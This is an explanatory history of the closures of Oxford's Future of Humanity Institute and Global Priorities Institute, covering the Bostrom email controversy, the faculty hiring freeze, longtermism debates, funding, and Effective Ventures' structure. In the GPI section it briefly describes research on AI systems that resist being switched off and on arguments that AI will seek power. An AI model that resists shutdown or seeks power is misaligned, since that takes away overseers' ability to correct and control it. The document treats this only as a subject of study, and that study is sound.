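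Bostrom's apology treats the slur and the claim about intelligence differently. He calls the slur repulsive and says he apologised within 24 hours in 1996. He repudiates the whole email and writes that it does not accurately represent his views, "then or now". On intelligence, he writes that unequal access to education, nutrients and health care is deeply unfair and sometimes leads to differences in cognitive capacity. But he leaves it to people with more knowledge to debate whether genes also contribute to differences between groups. He rejects eugenics as most people understand the word, but supports wide choice for parents who want genetic screening during fertility treatment.

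Many effective altruists disliked this text more than they expected to, and the passage on genes drew some of the sharpest criticism. A commenter on *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, a discussion on the same forum, called it a "dog-whistle" and thought he was mainly trying to limit the damage. Another found the apology insincere because Bostrom had not explained why he wrote the email or what had changed his mind. This objection is strong, because the apology's "then or now" is hard to reconcile with an email in which he said he thought the sentence was true. He may have meant that he had never felt the contempt the email expressed, but he did not say so.

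Bostrom said that the genetics of group differences was outside his expertise, but this was unlikely to reassure suspicious readers because he and Shulman had published a paper in 2014 on selecting embryos for intelligence. The paper compares embryos from the same parents, so it does not reveal a view about differences between populations, but a reader who knew of it might expect him to have one.

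Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned critic of the movement, had found the email. Torres and other critics treated it and the apology as evidence that eugenics was a motive for longtermism. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* connected the message to Bostrom's later writing on existential threats, in which he listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children than others.

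The evidence supports part of this charge. A founder of the field expressed racist views about intelligence at 23 and later treated the inheritance of intelligence as relevant to humanity's survival. But the main argument for longtermism, which Derek Parfit anticipated in 1984, does not depend on any belief about race or heredity.

Bostrom's supporters focused on the age of the email. In *I Support Bostrom*, a forum member argued that nobody should judge him by something he had written as a student decades earlier and no longer endorsed. One commenter replied that the apology was recent, and that if this was the best he could honestly write, they thought less of him as a "grand strategist for humanity". An FHI alumnus made a similar point to Ough, calling the apology "insensitive". The two sides were partly arguing about different things, because someone could forgive Bostrom for the email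 he wrote at 23 and still think he answered for it badly as a 49-year-old professor.

### Seven months without a director

Journalists reported the email within days. Early reports included The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom, Oxford Philosopher, Admits Writing Racist N-Word Email*. The university told The Daily Beast that it and the Faculty of Philosophy were investigating, and that it condemned "in the strongest terms possible" the views Bostrom had expressed. *Investigation launched into Oxford don's racist email*, in the student newspaper The Oxford Blue, described the message as a leak, though Bostrom had published it himself.

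The university suspended Bostrom during the investigation and barred him from contacting his colleagues or doing work for FHI. His staff wanted to know what would happen to the institute, but Ough heard that officials refused to speak to them, saying this was a matter for the director. A former member of staff described Bostrom as "an extreme stickler for rules", which suggests he did not try to run FHI informally while he was away.

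Nobody has published the exact dates of the suspension, but it ended after the university reached its finding on 10 August 2023, so it may have lasted seven months. FHI had depended on negotiation for any relief from the freeze, but during the suspension nobody had clear authority to negotiate for it, and more of its contracts were running out. Employers commonly bar a suspended person from contacting colleagues, to protect witnesses and the investigation. Here that precaution probably did unusual harm, whether or not anyone in the university intended it.

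A university representative told Bostrom, "we do not consider you to be a racist", and accepted that his apology was sincere. Bostrom returned to his duties and added an extract from the finding to the apology on his website. The extract also mentions the distress his actions had caused and praises his reflection on them. Bostrom chose the extract and left out part of the passage, and neither side has published the full letter, so it is unclear whether the university also criticised him or imposed conditions on his return.

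The finding concerned Bostrom's beliefs and sincerity. It did not settle whether his apology was adequate, and it did not bring back the staff FHI had lost.

### Attempts to rescue the institute

Senior staff looked for ways to save FHI throughout its last years. Ough describes four plans but does not date them and says little about how far they got.

One option was to split Bostrom's job, so that he would continue to direct research while a chief executive took over management. This would have addressed the main criticism in Owen Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter, because the chief executive could have given the faculty the attention that Bostrom did not, and tried to win back its trust. But hiring someone from outside would have been a new appointment, for which FHI needed the faculty's permission.

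The staff also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges. The faculty's freeze would not have applied to a college, but the college would have had to take responsibility for FHI's grants, contracts and disputes. Ough does not name a college that was willing to do so.

Discussions with the university's physicists seem to have been more serious. FHI had some connection to the subject, since Bostrom had studied physics and both Ord and Sandberg had written about how far a civilisation could expand through the universe. Physics is in a different division from philosophy, so a transfer would have given FHI new administrators and superiors while keeping it part of Oxford.

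FHI's staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy sabotaged the transfer. Ough reports the suspicion without evidence, and the motive is puzzling. If the philosophers found FHI too much work, a transfer would have relieved them of it. They may have had another reason to object, such as losing the income from FHI's grants. Alternatively, the physicists may have examined the institute's problems and decided not to take them on.

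FHI could also have left the university, as its governance team had done in 2021. As an independent charity, it could have hired and raised money without the faculty's permission. But the staff were reluctant to give up their association with Oxford. Their DPhil students were there, and Sandberg praised the city as an excellent home base with many friends. Oxford's prestige also helped to protect people who studied subjects that others found absurd.

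Bostrom had described this protection in a 2018 poem, which Sandberg reprints in the final report. He imagined FHI's researchers as superheroes whose costumes blended in with academic gowns, in a place where "our unusual proclivities are shielded from ridicule". The poem was a joke, but it identified a real advantage, since an official would probably take a paper on superintelligent machines more seriously if it came from Oxford than from an unknown charity.

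This reluctance is some of the best evidence that Oxford gave the field something its donors could not easily buy elsewhere. By 2023, though, the advantage was smaller. The governance team had kept its work going outside the university, and people who had once laughed at the risks of AI were beginning to take them seriously, partly because of FHI. Staff who stayed for the prestige had to accept a freeze that prevented them from hiring or raising money.

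### The closure and the statements about it

In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg writes that the faculty announced the decision, but Hammond remembered being "in this weird limbo for ages". In March 2024 a university IT worker interrupted Hammond at his desk in Trajan House, FHI's last office, to tell him that the institute was closing and he would have to return his computer. Hammond said he wasn't surprised to hear it that way.

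The university's research archive received Sandberg's final report on 12 April, and FHI closed four days later. University staff told the other occupants of Trajan House not to use the empty room. Ord invited the remaining staff and some friends to a pub, the Holly Bush, and gave a eulogy. He said that FHI's death had been "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough, but that the institute had greatly outlasted its first three years of funding. He thought that perhaps nothing would replace it and that this might be all right.

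Bostrom was working on a book in an Alpine chalet when FHI closed on 16 April. He told Ough that the news came as a relief, because he had expected the faculty to "let us bleed out". His reaction makes sense, since the governance team, most of the junior researchers and many of the administrators had already left, and the closure removed few more people from the Oxford group. It also ended Bostrom's authority to appoint researchers at Oxford, which the freeze had already reduced to almost nothing.

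In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" and listed the freeze and the decision on contracts. The university's statement, which The Oxford Times printed in full, was vaguer. Besides the remark about regular reviews of research structures, it contains only praise for FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field" and a prediction that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would continue the work. It does not mention the email or any fault on FHI's part.

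Bostrom told the Guardian, in remarks that the Oxford Times repeated, that "a pressure to conform began bearing down" on FHI and that there was "a death by bureaucracy". He connected the pressure to FHI being in a philosophy faculty when most of its researchers were not philosophers. He told Ough more specifically that the university had said it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. When he asked whether the email had anything to do with the decision, the university said it had not. Oxford has not contradicted his account.

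These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the university and FHI could have been describing the same problem. A researcher who waits months for a contract sees the delay as bureaucracy, even when the administrator processing it puts it down to a lack of time.

Press coverage depended heavily on FHI's side of the story, because the university had said so little. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* attributed the closure to bureaucratic hurdles, citing Sandberg's report, so it adds nothing independent to his account. The Guardian's headline described FHI as run by an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher", although Musk had been only one of its donors. Ough complained that the newspaper played up Musk's donation and retold effective altruism's scandals.

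Other reactions depended on what the writer already thought of FHI. *End of the Future of Humanity*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns on the social effects of genetic technology, accused Bostrom of trying to "slide away" from the email. It also dismissed Sandberg's defence that standards of offensiveness change over time. It said Bostrom apparently still believed the claim about intelligence, the opposite of what the university had found. Haggstrom removed "RIP" from the headline of his blog post on 19 April because he hoped that FHI's ideas and people would not rest in peace.

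### Administration and research standards

Friction between FHI and its faculty is the explanation for the closure that best fits the dates. The friction went back at least to 2011, well before any public scandal, and several of FHI's own senior people admit that the institute handled it badly. This explanation doesn't require anyone in the faculty to have objected to existential risk as a subject.

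A shortage of administrators explains the freeze better than it explains the closure. In 2020 the faculty was managing a large institute that was trying to hire quickly. By June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size, and it kept shrinking. If the faculty had only lacked the capacity to manage 40 people, it should have found the remaining staff easier to manage.

The university's later actions also make this explanation less convincing. According to "The Misfit Prodigy", the chapter on FHI in Ough (2025), Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty within four months of the closure. The lab promised "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. A university normally needs more than four months to plan a new research centre, so the faculty was probably preparing for the lab while the university was telling Bostrom that it could not manage FHI.

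Ough assumes that Oxford designed the lab as a replacement, but his only evidence is the similarity of subject. New donations often include money for administration, and the lab had entirely different staff, with whom the faculty had no history of disputes. "Operational bandwidth" may therefore have meant that the faculty had time but was unwilling to spend any more of it on FHI, which would still be a real administrative reason.

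The lab is also relevant to the idea that FHI and the philosophers valued different research. Ough writes that the lab paid much more deference to classical philosophy than FHI had, which suggests that the faculty was willing to study AI and the future in a form closer to its own discipline. The Global Priorities Institute, which published papers that philosophers recognised, was also still open in the faculty when FHI closed.

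The order of events fits this explanation too, since FHI's move away from conventional papers began several years before the freeze. But the faculty had tolerated FHI for more than a decade, including the years when it worked on brain emulation. The difference in standards probably matters most in explaining why the faculty did little to save FHI once it became difficult to run, since a department will put up with much more trouble for work it admires.

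### Reputation and hostility

The freeze began about two years before the FTX collapse and the email scandal, so neither can have caused it. FHI's governance team had also left, and Cotton-Barratt had resigned, before either event. FHI had already lost so many people by then that its decline is hard to attribute mainly to the scandals.

The scandals could still have affected whether FHI survived. The suspension left it without a negotiator for most of 2023, and a college or department considering a rescue would have had to defend its decision to people who had read about the email. The university had publicly condemned Bostrom's views in January, before it finished investigating them. Its finding came in August, only a few months before the decision on contracts, and if its officials still regarded FHI as an embarrassment, closing the institute was an easy solution.

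The university's denial to Bostrom is weak evidence that the email did not influence the closure. The university had cleared him of being a racist, so admitting that the email had played a part would have been awkward and possibly legally risky. But there is no direct evidence that it did, and the expiry of FHI's contracts is enough to explain the timing.

Effective altruism's reputation is an even weaker explanation. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Ough that the university had "a weird beef" with the movement, and thought personal grudges were the cause. Ough adds that effective altruism's uncompromising utilitarianism can annoy people. But FHI moved into the same building as the movement's main charities in May 2021, several months after the freeze began, so the move cannot have caused the freeze. The Global Priorities Institute, which employed Will MacAskill,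 outlasted FHI by more than a year, so closing FHI in 2024 still left the university with an obvious connection to effective altruism.

FHI's staff had grounds for suspecting hostility. The freeze lasted more than three years, the university would not talk to them during the suspension, and at least one of them heard about the closure from an IT worker. But carelessness or overwork could also explain all of this. The suspected sabotage of the physics transfer would be much stronger evidence of malice, but no known document or witness supports it.

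The August 2023 finding that cleared Bostrom is evidence against a coordinated plan to destroy FHI. He had written a racist email, and a public outcry and a formal investigation followed, in which the faculty took part. Officials who wanted to close the institute had an excellent pretext and did not use it. Some philosophers may still have disliked Bostrom or resented his fame, and the faculty could let the contracts lapse for reasons unrelated to the email. Bostrom called his situation with the faculty "intolerable", but he spoke gently to Ough about the people who worked there.

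Ord's word "overdetermined" is therefore partly right. The freeze and the short contracts would probably have ended FHI around 2024 even without a scandal, unless someone had lifted the freeze or moved the institute. The events of 2022 and 2023 made both less likely. The freeze probably came from years of poor relations with a faculty that did not value FHI's work enough to keep repairing them.

### Records that could settle the question

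The faculty's minutes from 2020 would be the most useful evidence, because they might show whether its officers imposed the freeze over workload, unpaid costs, complaints, or doubts about research. The terms of the freeze would also show what FHI had to do to end it. If the faculty set reasonable conditions and Bostrom ignored them, he would bear much more of the blame. If it set none, the staff's belief that the freeze was meant to restrict them would be much more plausible.

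Records from late 2023 could show who made the final decision and whether anyone mentioned the email. According to FHI's statement, the faculty made the decision on contracts, but the university announced the closure, and no public document explains how the contract decision led to it. The correspondence with the physicists would show whether the philosophers blocked a transfer. It would also help to know whether Open Philanthropy offered to pay for more administrators in the last months, because if the faculty refused, a shortage of capacity would be a poor excuse.

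Some of FHI's own evidence is also unavailable. When staff listed threats to the institute in 2019, they added the risk that too much of its research would end up in private Google documents, and ten people voted for it. According to the veteran who told Ough about the exercise, the list itself seems to have ended up in a private document too.

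## The Global Priorities Institute, 2018–2025

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is the closest thing to a control case for FHI. It belonged to the same faculty and had the same main funder, but it aimed for ordinary academic standing, which FHI had largely stopped seeking. GPI outlasted FHI by only fifteen months, though it should have fared better if FHI failed mainly because it neglected academic conventions.

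### Unusual questions, standard methods

GPI's founding director was Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher who wrote her doctorate on the symmetries of spacetime before turning to ethics. According to the EA Forum wiki's entry *Global Priorities Institute*, the institute opened in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and £2 million pledged by two private philanthropists. Open Philanthropy expected its first grant to pay for three junior research fellows in philosophy or economics, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars.

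The Global Priorities Institute promised on its home page to favour projects that "the normal run of academic research" was unlikely to produce, but it also wanted academics to take those projects up. A reader of *Introducing GPI's new research agenda*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked where to publish a reply to one of GPI's papers and was told that any medium would do, but that GPI particularly encouraged academic publications.

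GPI studied unusual subjects with methods that philosophers and economists already accepted. Its researchers circulated drafts in a working paper series before sending them to journals such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. The series also took papers by outsiders. Over seven years the institute held 20 workshops, as well as public lectures in memory of Derek Parfit and of Tony Atkinson, an economist who studied inequality. A summer fellowship introduced early-career researchers to the field, and a predoctoral programme gave young economists research experience before they moved on to other universities.

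### The case for strong longtermism

GPI's best-known paper is "The Case for Strong Longtermism", which Greaves and Will MacAskill first released as a working paper in 2019. They argue that in the most important decisions we face today, the best options are those that are best for the far future, meaning everything more than a century away. They have in mind decisions such as how a philanthropist should spend a fortune or which career a graduate should choose.

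The argument has three main premises:

- The future could contain vastly more people than are alive now.
- Some actions today, such as reducing the risk of extinction, would predictably improve that future.
- A benefit counts equally whenever it occurs, and we should multiply its size by its probability.

To show how these combine, Greaves and MacAskill use deliberately cautious figures. One of their lower estimates of the future is 100 trillion lives, or ten billion people per century for a million years. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1 per cent or more and suppose that $1 billion, carefully spent, would cut that chance by a hundredth, which is a reduction of one in 100,000. With 100 trillion lives at stake, that would save a billion lives on average, or one per dollar.

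Giving $100 to this work would therefore do as much good, on average, as saving 100 lives. If insecticide-treated bed nets save a life for about $4,000, the same $100 spent on nets saves a fortieth of a life, or 4,000 times less. The difference becomes far larger if people settle space.

None of these inputs is a measurement. Nobody has observed how much $1 billion reduces the risk from AI, and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Greaves and MacAskill answer that the future is so large that the conclusion holds despite big errors. That is true if the errors are only in the size of the numbers, but not if we can't tell whether an action will make the distant future better or worse, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. Andreas Mogensen explored this problem at GPI in "Maximal Cluelessness".

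Another worry is that the argument lets a tiny chance of an enormous gain outweigh any certain benefit, which philosophers call fanaticism. GPI's researchers wrote about it at length. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that every way of valuing uncertain prospects has at least one unattractive feature. Some theories require giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something far better. Others require passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slight increase in risk. The rest allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Because the alternatives also have unattractive features, the result makes fanaticism harder to dismiss, but it does not show that fanaticism is right. Beckstead had also investigated GPI's first grant as an Open Philanthropy officer.

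### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad joined GPI as a postdoctoral researcher in 2020. Many people in the field believe both that the risk of existential catastrophe is very high, perhaps 20 per cent a century, and that reducing this risk is astronomically valuable. Thorstad criticised this combination of views in "High Risk, Low Reward", published in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in 2023. He argued that the higher the risk is, the weaker the case for astronomical value becomes, even though the two views seem to support each other.

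His simplest model makes three assumptions. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*. The risk of catastrophe is the same in every century, *r*. Anything we do now reduces the risk in this century only. The expected value of the future is then the sum of each century's value multiplied by the chance that we survive it, or *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If the risk is 20 per cent per century, the future is worth four centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would make this century certain, and we could still expect four more after it, so the future would be worth five. If the risk is 1 per cent, the same intervention raises the future's value from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, and it can never be larger in this model because the danger returns in the next century.

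The model makes a big difference to the comparison with bed nets. If the risk is 20 per cent a century and ten billion people live in each century, surviving this one is worth five centuries, or 50 billion lives, instead of 100 trillion. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion cuts the risk by one in 100,000, the money then saves 500,000 lives on average, at $2,000 each. That is still twice as good as the nets, but no longer 4,000 times as good, and a modest error in any of the guesses could reverse the advantage.

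Thorstad also tries assumptions more favourable to longtermism. If the value of successive centuries grows in the proportions 1, 2, 3 and so on, removing this century's 20 per cent risk is worth five times the present century's value. If it grows as 1, 4, 9 and so on, removing the risk is worth 45 times that value. Thorstad doesn't deny that preventing catastrophe is worthwhile, but he argues that these benefits, though large, are far smaller than the trillions of lives in the usual argument.

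Longtermists can escape the result by assuming, as Toby Ord does in *The Precipice*, that humanity will reach safety after a short period of high risk. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one, removing this century's risk is worth about 200 centuries. But if the 20 per cent risk lasts for ten centuries, removing it from this century is worth only about 28, because humanity would probably die out in one of the other nine.

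Thorstad therefore asks why we should expect risk to fall so soon and so far. He considers two possible reasons, that people will settle other planets and that richer societies will spend more on safety, and finds neither convincing. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner defend the second in a GPI working paper. They model an economy in which people value extra consumption less as they grow richer, so they give up more of it for safety, and risk may eventually decline. Thorstad replies that the model ties risk to consumption, while the people most worried about extinction expect it to come from new technology.

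Longtermists can also reply that even if a safe future is unlikely, a small chance of a very safe one can account for most of the expected value. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the risk falls to one in a million per century after this one, removing the present risk is worth about 2,000 centuries on average. The disagreement is then about how confident we must be in such a scenario before we let it guide us, which reopens the dispute about fanaticism. Neither side can settle it with evidence about the past, because no civilisation has yet been through the period in question.

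### A critic on the staff

Thorstad wrote several other papers in the same spirit at GPI. In "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk" he argues that common estimates ignore background risk and treat population growth too simply. He also argued against the idea that AI will improve itself explosively, and against theorems that supposedly show that AI systems will seek power. He started a blog, *Reflective Altruism*, and while still at GPI he applied on the funding site Manifund for money to run it. In the proposal, which had the same name as the blog, he estimated his costs at about $550 a year for web hosting, Twitter and text-to-speech software.

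Thorstad was not sidelined for disagreeing with the institute's founder. He edited *Essays on Longtermism* with Greaves and Jacob Barrett, and Oxford University Press published the book, which includes Greaves and MacAskill's paper, in 2025. GPI also kept its main donor, at least at first. Open Philanthropy made two more grants in 2023, the year "High Risk, Low Reward" came out. Other contributors to the book also doubted parts of the longtermist case. The economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden found that preventing extinction is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes for the sake of people alive today, which leaves longtermism with a limited role.

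This is good evidence that GPI had no orthodoxy about answers, but weak evidence that it had none about which questions to ask. Thorstad and Greaves disagreed about how much it is worth to prevent extinction, but both approached the question with expected values and models of future population. Carla Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that the field should study vulnerability and ask citizens what they value, which would have required different specialists. Thorstad also aimed his public writing at effective altruists. In *Blog update* (2024), he describes engaging with their community as part of the blog's mission, so even his criticism was partly a conversation within the movement.

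### Eva Vivalt and the three agendas

Greaves stepped down in 2022, and Eva Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto, took over early in 2023. Vivalt's research had given her a particular interest in uncertainty. She had collected estimates of the effects of popular aid programmes, such as bed nets, deworming drugs and cash transfers, hoping to learn which worked best, and found that the results varied enormously from place to place. She reasoned that if effects are this hard to predict in a field with so much evidence, they must be harder to predict in fields with less, a doubt that applies even more strongly to claims about the next million years.

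In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt wrote that GPI's economists had mostly done theory and that she wanted more empirical research. She also planned to build a network of economists at other universities, move into psychology and see whether GPI could contribute to debates about AI.

The empirical work included a test of a method for predicting a policy's long-term effects from its early results. David Rhys Bernard, Jojo Lee and Victor Yaneng Wang applied the method to nine long-running randomised trials in development economics and compared its predictions with the actual outcomes.

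GPI's turn to AI shows in its list of publications, where all 13 philosophy papers under the heading of risks from AI date from 2023 or later. Elliott Thornley worked on how to build an AI system that does not resist being switched off, a problem that FHI's Stuart Armstrong had studied earlier. Thornley (2025), *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training systems to have preferences between futures of the same length but none between futures of different lengths. Such a system might prefer doing a task well in the next hour to doing it badly, but it would have no reason to spend resources on running for two hours instead of one.

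GPI's previous research agenda covered philosophy and economics together, but in November 2024 the institute published separate agendas for philosophy, economics and psychology (Global Priorities Institute, 2024). The philosophy agenda had sections on the long-term future, the moral status of animals and digital minds, AI, and how to set priorities across all of these. The economics agenda included forecasting, philanthropy, growth, population and catastrophic risks.

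Some readers thought GPI had expanded into the wrong field. One commenter argued that institutions, politics and culture shape decisions about nuclear weapons or pandemics much more than individual psychology does, and that psychology should make up perhaps 5 to 20 per cent of a programme on such decisions. He blamed effective altruists' late start on AI governance on their neglect of the other social sciences. Lucius Caviola, who led GPI's work in psychology, replied that social psychology already takes account of institutions and that people's beliefs affect how institutions behave. Both points can be true, but the commenter's concern about GPI's choice of disciplines still applies, because GPI never built a team of political scientists or historians.

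Vivalt said that the agendas were mainly for researchers elsewhere. She described GPI's own economics and psychology groups as "stubs", said that most of the research it supported happened at other universities, and took this as a sign that the field had matured. GPI's list of publications partly supports her. Only 15 of the 43 papers under six economics headings have an author who was on GPI's staff, whereas staff wrote or co-wrote 32 of the 40 philosophy papers on future generations. By this measure, Oxford had left much more of the economics than of the philosophy to researchers elsewhere. The list covers only authors with some link to GPI, so it can't show how many academics took up these questions without one.

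### Open Philanthropy's grants and the route through a charity

Open Philanthropy lists six grants to GPI, worth $17.6 million in all.

| Date | Amount | Route | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018, increased August 2019 | $3,112,969 over five years | Americans for Oxford, which passes on gifts from American donors | General support |
| April 2020 | $3,298,715 | The university | General support |
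| June 2021 | $3,333,997 over four years | The university | General support |
| August 2022 | $2,296,001 over two years | Not stated | General support |
| February 2023 | $2,506,291 | Effective Ventures | Operational costs |
| October 2023 (two grants) | $3,078,461 | Effective Ventures and the university | Operational costs |

Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding GPI changed. It made the 2018 grant as part of its support for effective altruism. According to Open Philanthropy, a committee on effective altruism set the size of the 2020 grant by combining its members' judgements. The 2021 grant was meant to enlarge the community of researchers on humanity's long-run future, according to Good Ventures, the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give their money. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute* (2022) lists the grants under global catastrophic risks from August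 2022. GPI was broadening into psychology and animal minds while its main donor was classifying it more narrowly.

Open Philanthropy's grant pages do not explain why money started to go through the charity Effective Ventures, but the reason may have been practical. The February 2023 grant was for "operational costs", and GPI had its offices in Trajan House alongside the movement's charities. Effective Ventures already covered office costs for both FHI and GPI, and it overspent on them in the year to June 2022. A charity could also pay for an event or an administrator without sending each item through the university's accounts.

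The route may also have been meant to protect the funding from a freeze like the one on FHI, which by 2023 had lasted more than two years and left Open Philanthropy's grants there unspent. This is a guess from the timing, and it can't be the full explanation, because Open Philanthropy sent part of the October 2023 money through the university.

### The closure

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025. It gave no reason on its closing page, which it left online with its agendas and publications. Any explanation therefore rests on what was happening in the months before.

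Funding is the most likely cause. The last grant on Open Philanthropy's list is from October 2023, and the four-year grant from 2021 would have run out in mid-2025, within weeks of the closure. When a commenter asked in late 2024 how GPI could broaden its agenda with less money, Vivalt conceded that "the funding environment is not as free as it was previously". But she also said that GPI had other funders, that grants could pay for activities many years ahead, and that the dates on Open Philanthropy's website were a poor guide to GPI's finances. The commenter also had the impression that GPI had stopped hiring postdoctoral researchers, which Vivalt neither confirmed nor denied.

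She did explain why GPI had not run its Global Priorities Fellowship for doctoral students that year. The fellowship took up a great deal of researchers' time at one point in the year, and most of the benefit came from a few participants, so she thought GPI could run it less often and be more selective. Saving money was a side benefit. If she was right, the cancellation was not a sign of a financial crisis.

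Vivalt had already resigned, for what she called personal reasons, and Adam Bales, a philosopher at GPI who worked on AI risk, was to be acting director "in the interim". That phrase suggests that GPI still expected to appoint a permanent successor. The announcement of the agendas also invited other researchers to collaborate, which suggests that GPI planned to continue, and the institute scheduled a Parfit Memorial Lecture for 16 June 2025, six weeks before it closed. Either the decision to close came late or GPI carried on as normal after making it.

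The faculty, which had let FHI's contracts lapse, may have played a part in the closure. An institute without a permanent director or new grants would have been easy to close. But no known evidence shows that the faculty restricted GPI's hiring or fundraising, and nobody from GPI has publicly described a quarrel like FHI's. Given how little is known, a donor's decision, a failure to find a director or the faculty's reluctance to continue could each explain the closure.

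### What the comparison with FHI supports

Open Philanthropy gave GPI $17.6 million and FHI about $17 million, counting FHI's 2017 grant, the firm part of its 2018 awards and the 2021 grant for its training scheme. FHI could not spend a large part of its money. There is no sign that GPI had the same problem, and it stayed small enough for a faculty to manage without much strain.

The audiences for their work differed more. FHI reached prime ministers and the general public through reports, popular books and Bostrom's lectures, while GPI mostly reached other academics. After FHI closed, one commenter on *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* named GPI as its closest remaining counterpart in Oxford, but GPI had no equivalent of FHI's biosecurity or AI governance teams. GPI had set out to persuade philosophers and economists, and it succeeded by their usual standard of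 publishing papers in leading journals.

GPI closed only eight months after Ough wrote that it had survived the faculty's bureaucracy. Its respectable papers probably did spare it an open conflict with the philosophers, which supports the view that FHI's habits caused much of its trouble. But they did not bring permanent posts for GPI's research fellows, and the institute, like FHI, depended on grants that expired.

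What else GPI's closure shows depends on the missing reason for it. If Open Philanthropy's money ran out, the closure shows that a donor in California could end a line of research at Oxford without any dispute in the university. If the faculty chose to end it, FHI's defenders have a better case that the philosophers did not want such institutes at all, however well they behaved. Comparing only two institutes, which differed in size, subject and leadership, can't separate these effects.

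### Where its researchers went

Greaves, GPI's founder, is still a professor of philosophy at Oxford. Thorstad had moved to Vanderbilt University in Tennessee before the closure and continues to write about longtermism. Vivalt had kept her position in Toronto throughout and returned there each autumn to teach. These three lost a meeting place and some colleagues when GPI closed, but they kept their careers. The closure was probably harder on the junior research fellows, whose jobs depended on the institute.

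Alumni of the predoctoral programme are spread more widely. GPI placed 14 of them in economics departments and business schools: nine in the United States, two at the London School of Economics, and one each at Oxford, Toulouse and Zurich. They answer to departments with no connection to the Oxford group, which is consistent with a dispersal of people. But they have no obligation to keep working on GPI's questions, and a young economist who needs tenure has good reasons to choose more familiar ones.

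No organisation has taken over GPI's full programme. Forethought, an Oxford research group where MacAskill works, now focuses on advanced AI, a much narrower subject than GPI's question of how to compare all the world's problems. GPI wrote on its closing page that "a community of interested researchers" will carry on parts of its work, and invited readers to sign up for news of any future project that continues its mission.

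## The Centre for Effective Altruism and its charities, 2021–2026

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was never part of the university, so no faculty could stop it from hiring or raising money. Its legal parent, the charity Effective Ventures, could also take in people who had left FHI to escape the freeze. FHI's governance team, the Centre for the Governance of AI, left the university in 2021, and by November 2022 it was one of about a dozen projects inside Effective Ventures. Because these projects shared one legal identity, all of them were at risk when a major donor, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt that month. Effective Ventures survived, and its trustees then decided to break it up.

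### One charity for a dozen projects

The charity was itself called the Centre for Effective Altruism when it began in 2011, and a project inside it later used the same name. The board eventually renamed the charity Effective Ventures to avoid confusion, so CEA is now the name of the project alone. Even then, a reader of the movement's online forum had to ask which of the two had changed its name, in a post called *Can someone clarify whether I'm interpreting this paragraph correctly?*

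Effective Ventures was two charities, one British and one American, with separate boards. The fullest inside account is *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* by Zachary Robinson, a former Open Philanthropy chief of staff who took charge of the American charity in January 2023. It lists the projects the two charities housed when FTX collapsed, including CEA, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can, the governance centre, the grant-maker EA Funds, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, MacAskill's Forethought Foundation, and the magazine *Asterisk*. *Asterisk* later published Ough's history of FHI, one of the main accounts of the institute's end. The magazine had ties to the Oxford group, but the history gives Bostrom's critics plenty of space.

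A charity that works this way is called a fiscal sponsor. It lends its legal status to projects that have none of their own, receives their donations, signs their contracts and employs their staff. A new project can start work without registering a charity or hiring an accountant, and projects can share administrative costs.

Projects under one sponsor also share the risk. Suppose a sponsor holds £2 million for each of nine projects, and a tenth has already spent £4.5 million from a donor who turns out to be a fraud. The tenth project is not a legal entity, so the donor's creditors can pursue only the sponsor. If they recover the full amount, the sponsor may have to take a quarter of the other nine projects' money to pay them.

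Effective Ventures was poorly prepared for this. Neither charity had a chief executive, so volunteer trustees made the main decisions and divided their time among all the projects. The British charity's only lawyer had started in July 2022. The projects had a combined budget of more than $100 million, but nobody had written rules for what would happen if one ran out of money or endangered the others.

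Robinson thinks the trustees on the shared board had too little time to oversee each project properly. This suggests that the projects mostly chose their own work, even though legal responsibility for them was concentrated in Effective Ventures.

### Trajan House and Wytham Abbey

FHI and CEA were neighbours at Trajan House from 2021, and had shared a building before that. KindLink's directory entry *Centre for Effective Altruism* gives CEA's earlier address as Littlegate House, FHI's former building.

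Sharing a building made it as easy to spread enthusiasm for a donor as to exchange ideas. Ough writes that in the summer of 2022 every other person at Trajan House seemed to be travelling to and from the Bahamas, where FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, lived.

Wytham Abbey, Effective Ventures' conference centre, could bring visitors to Oxford for a few days at a time, whereas Trajan House gave people in the city a place to work every day. Open Philanthropy had funded the abbey.

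A commenter on the *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* thought that Effective Ventures and Open Philanthropy were selling to protect their reputations, without having worked out whether the house was good value. On this view, charities that promote cost-effectiveness had failed to apply it themselves. The objection is only partly convincing, because if a manor house puts off donors and recruits, that loss belongs in the calculation. But nobody can measure the loss well, so a charity can use reputation to justify almost any decision, and outsiders can't check whether it did the calculation.

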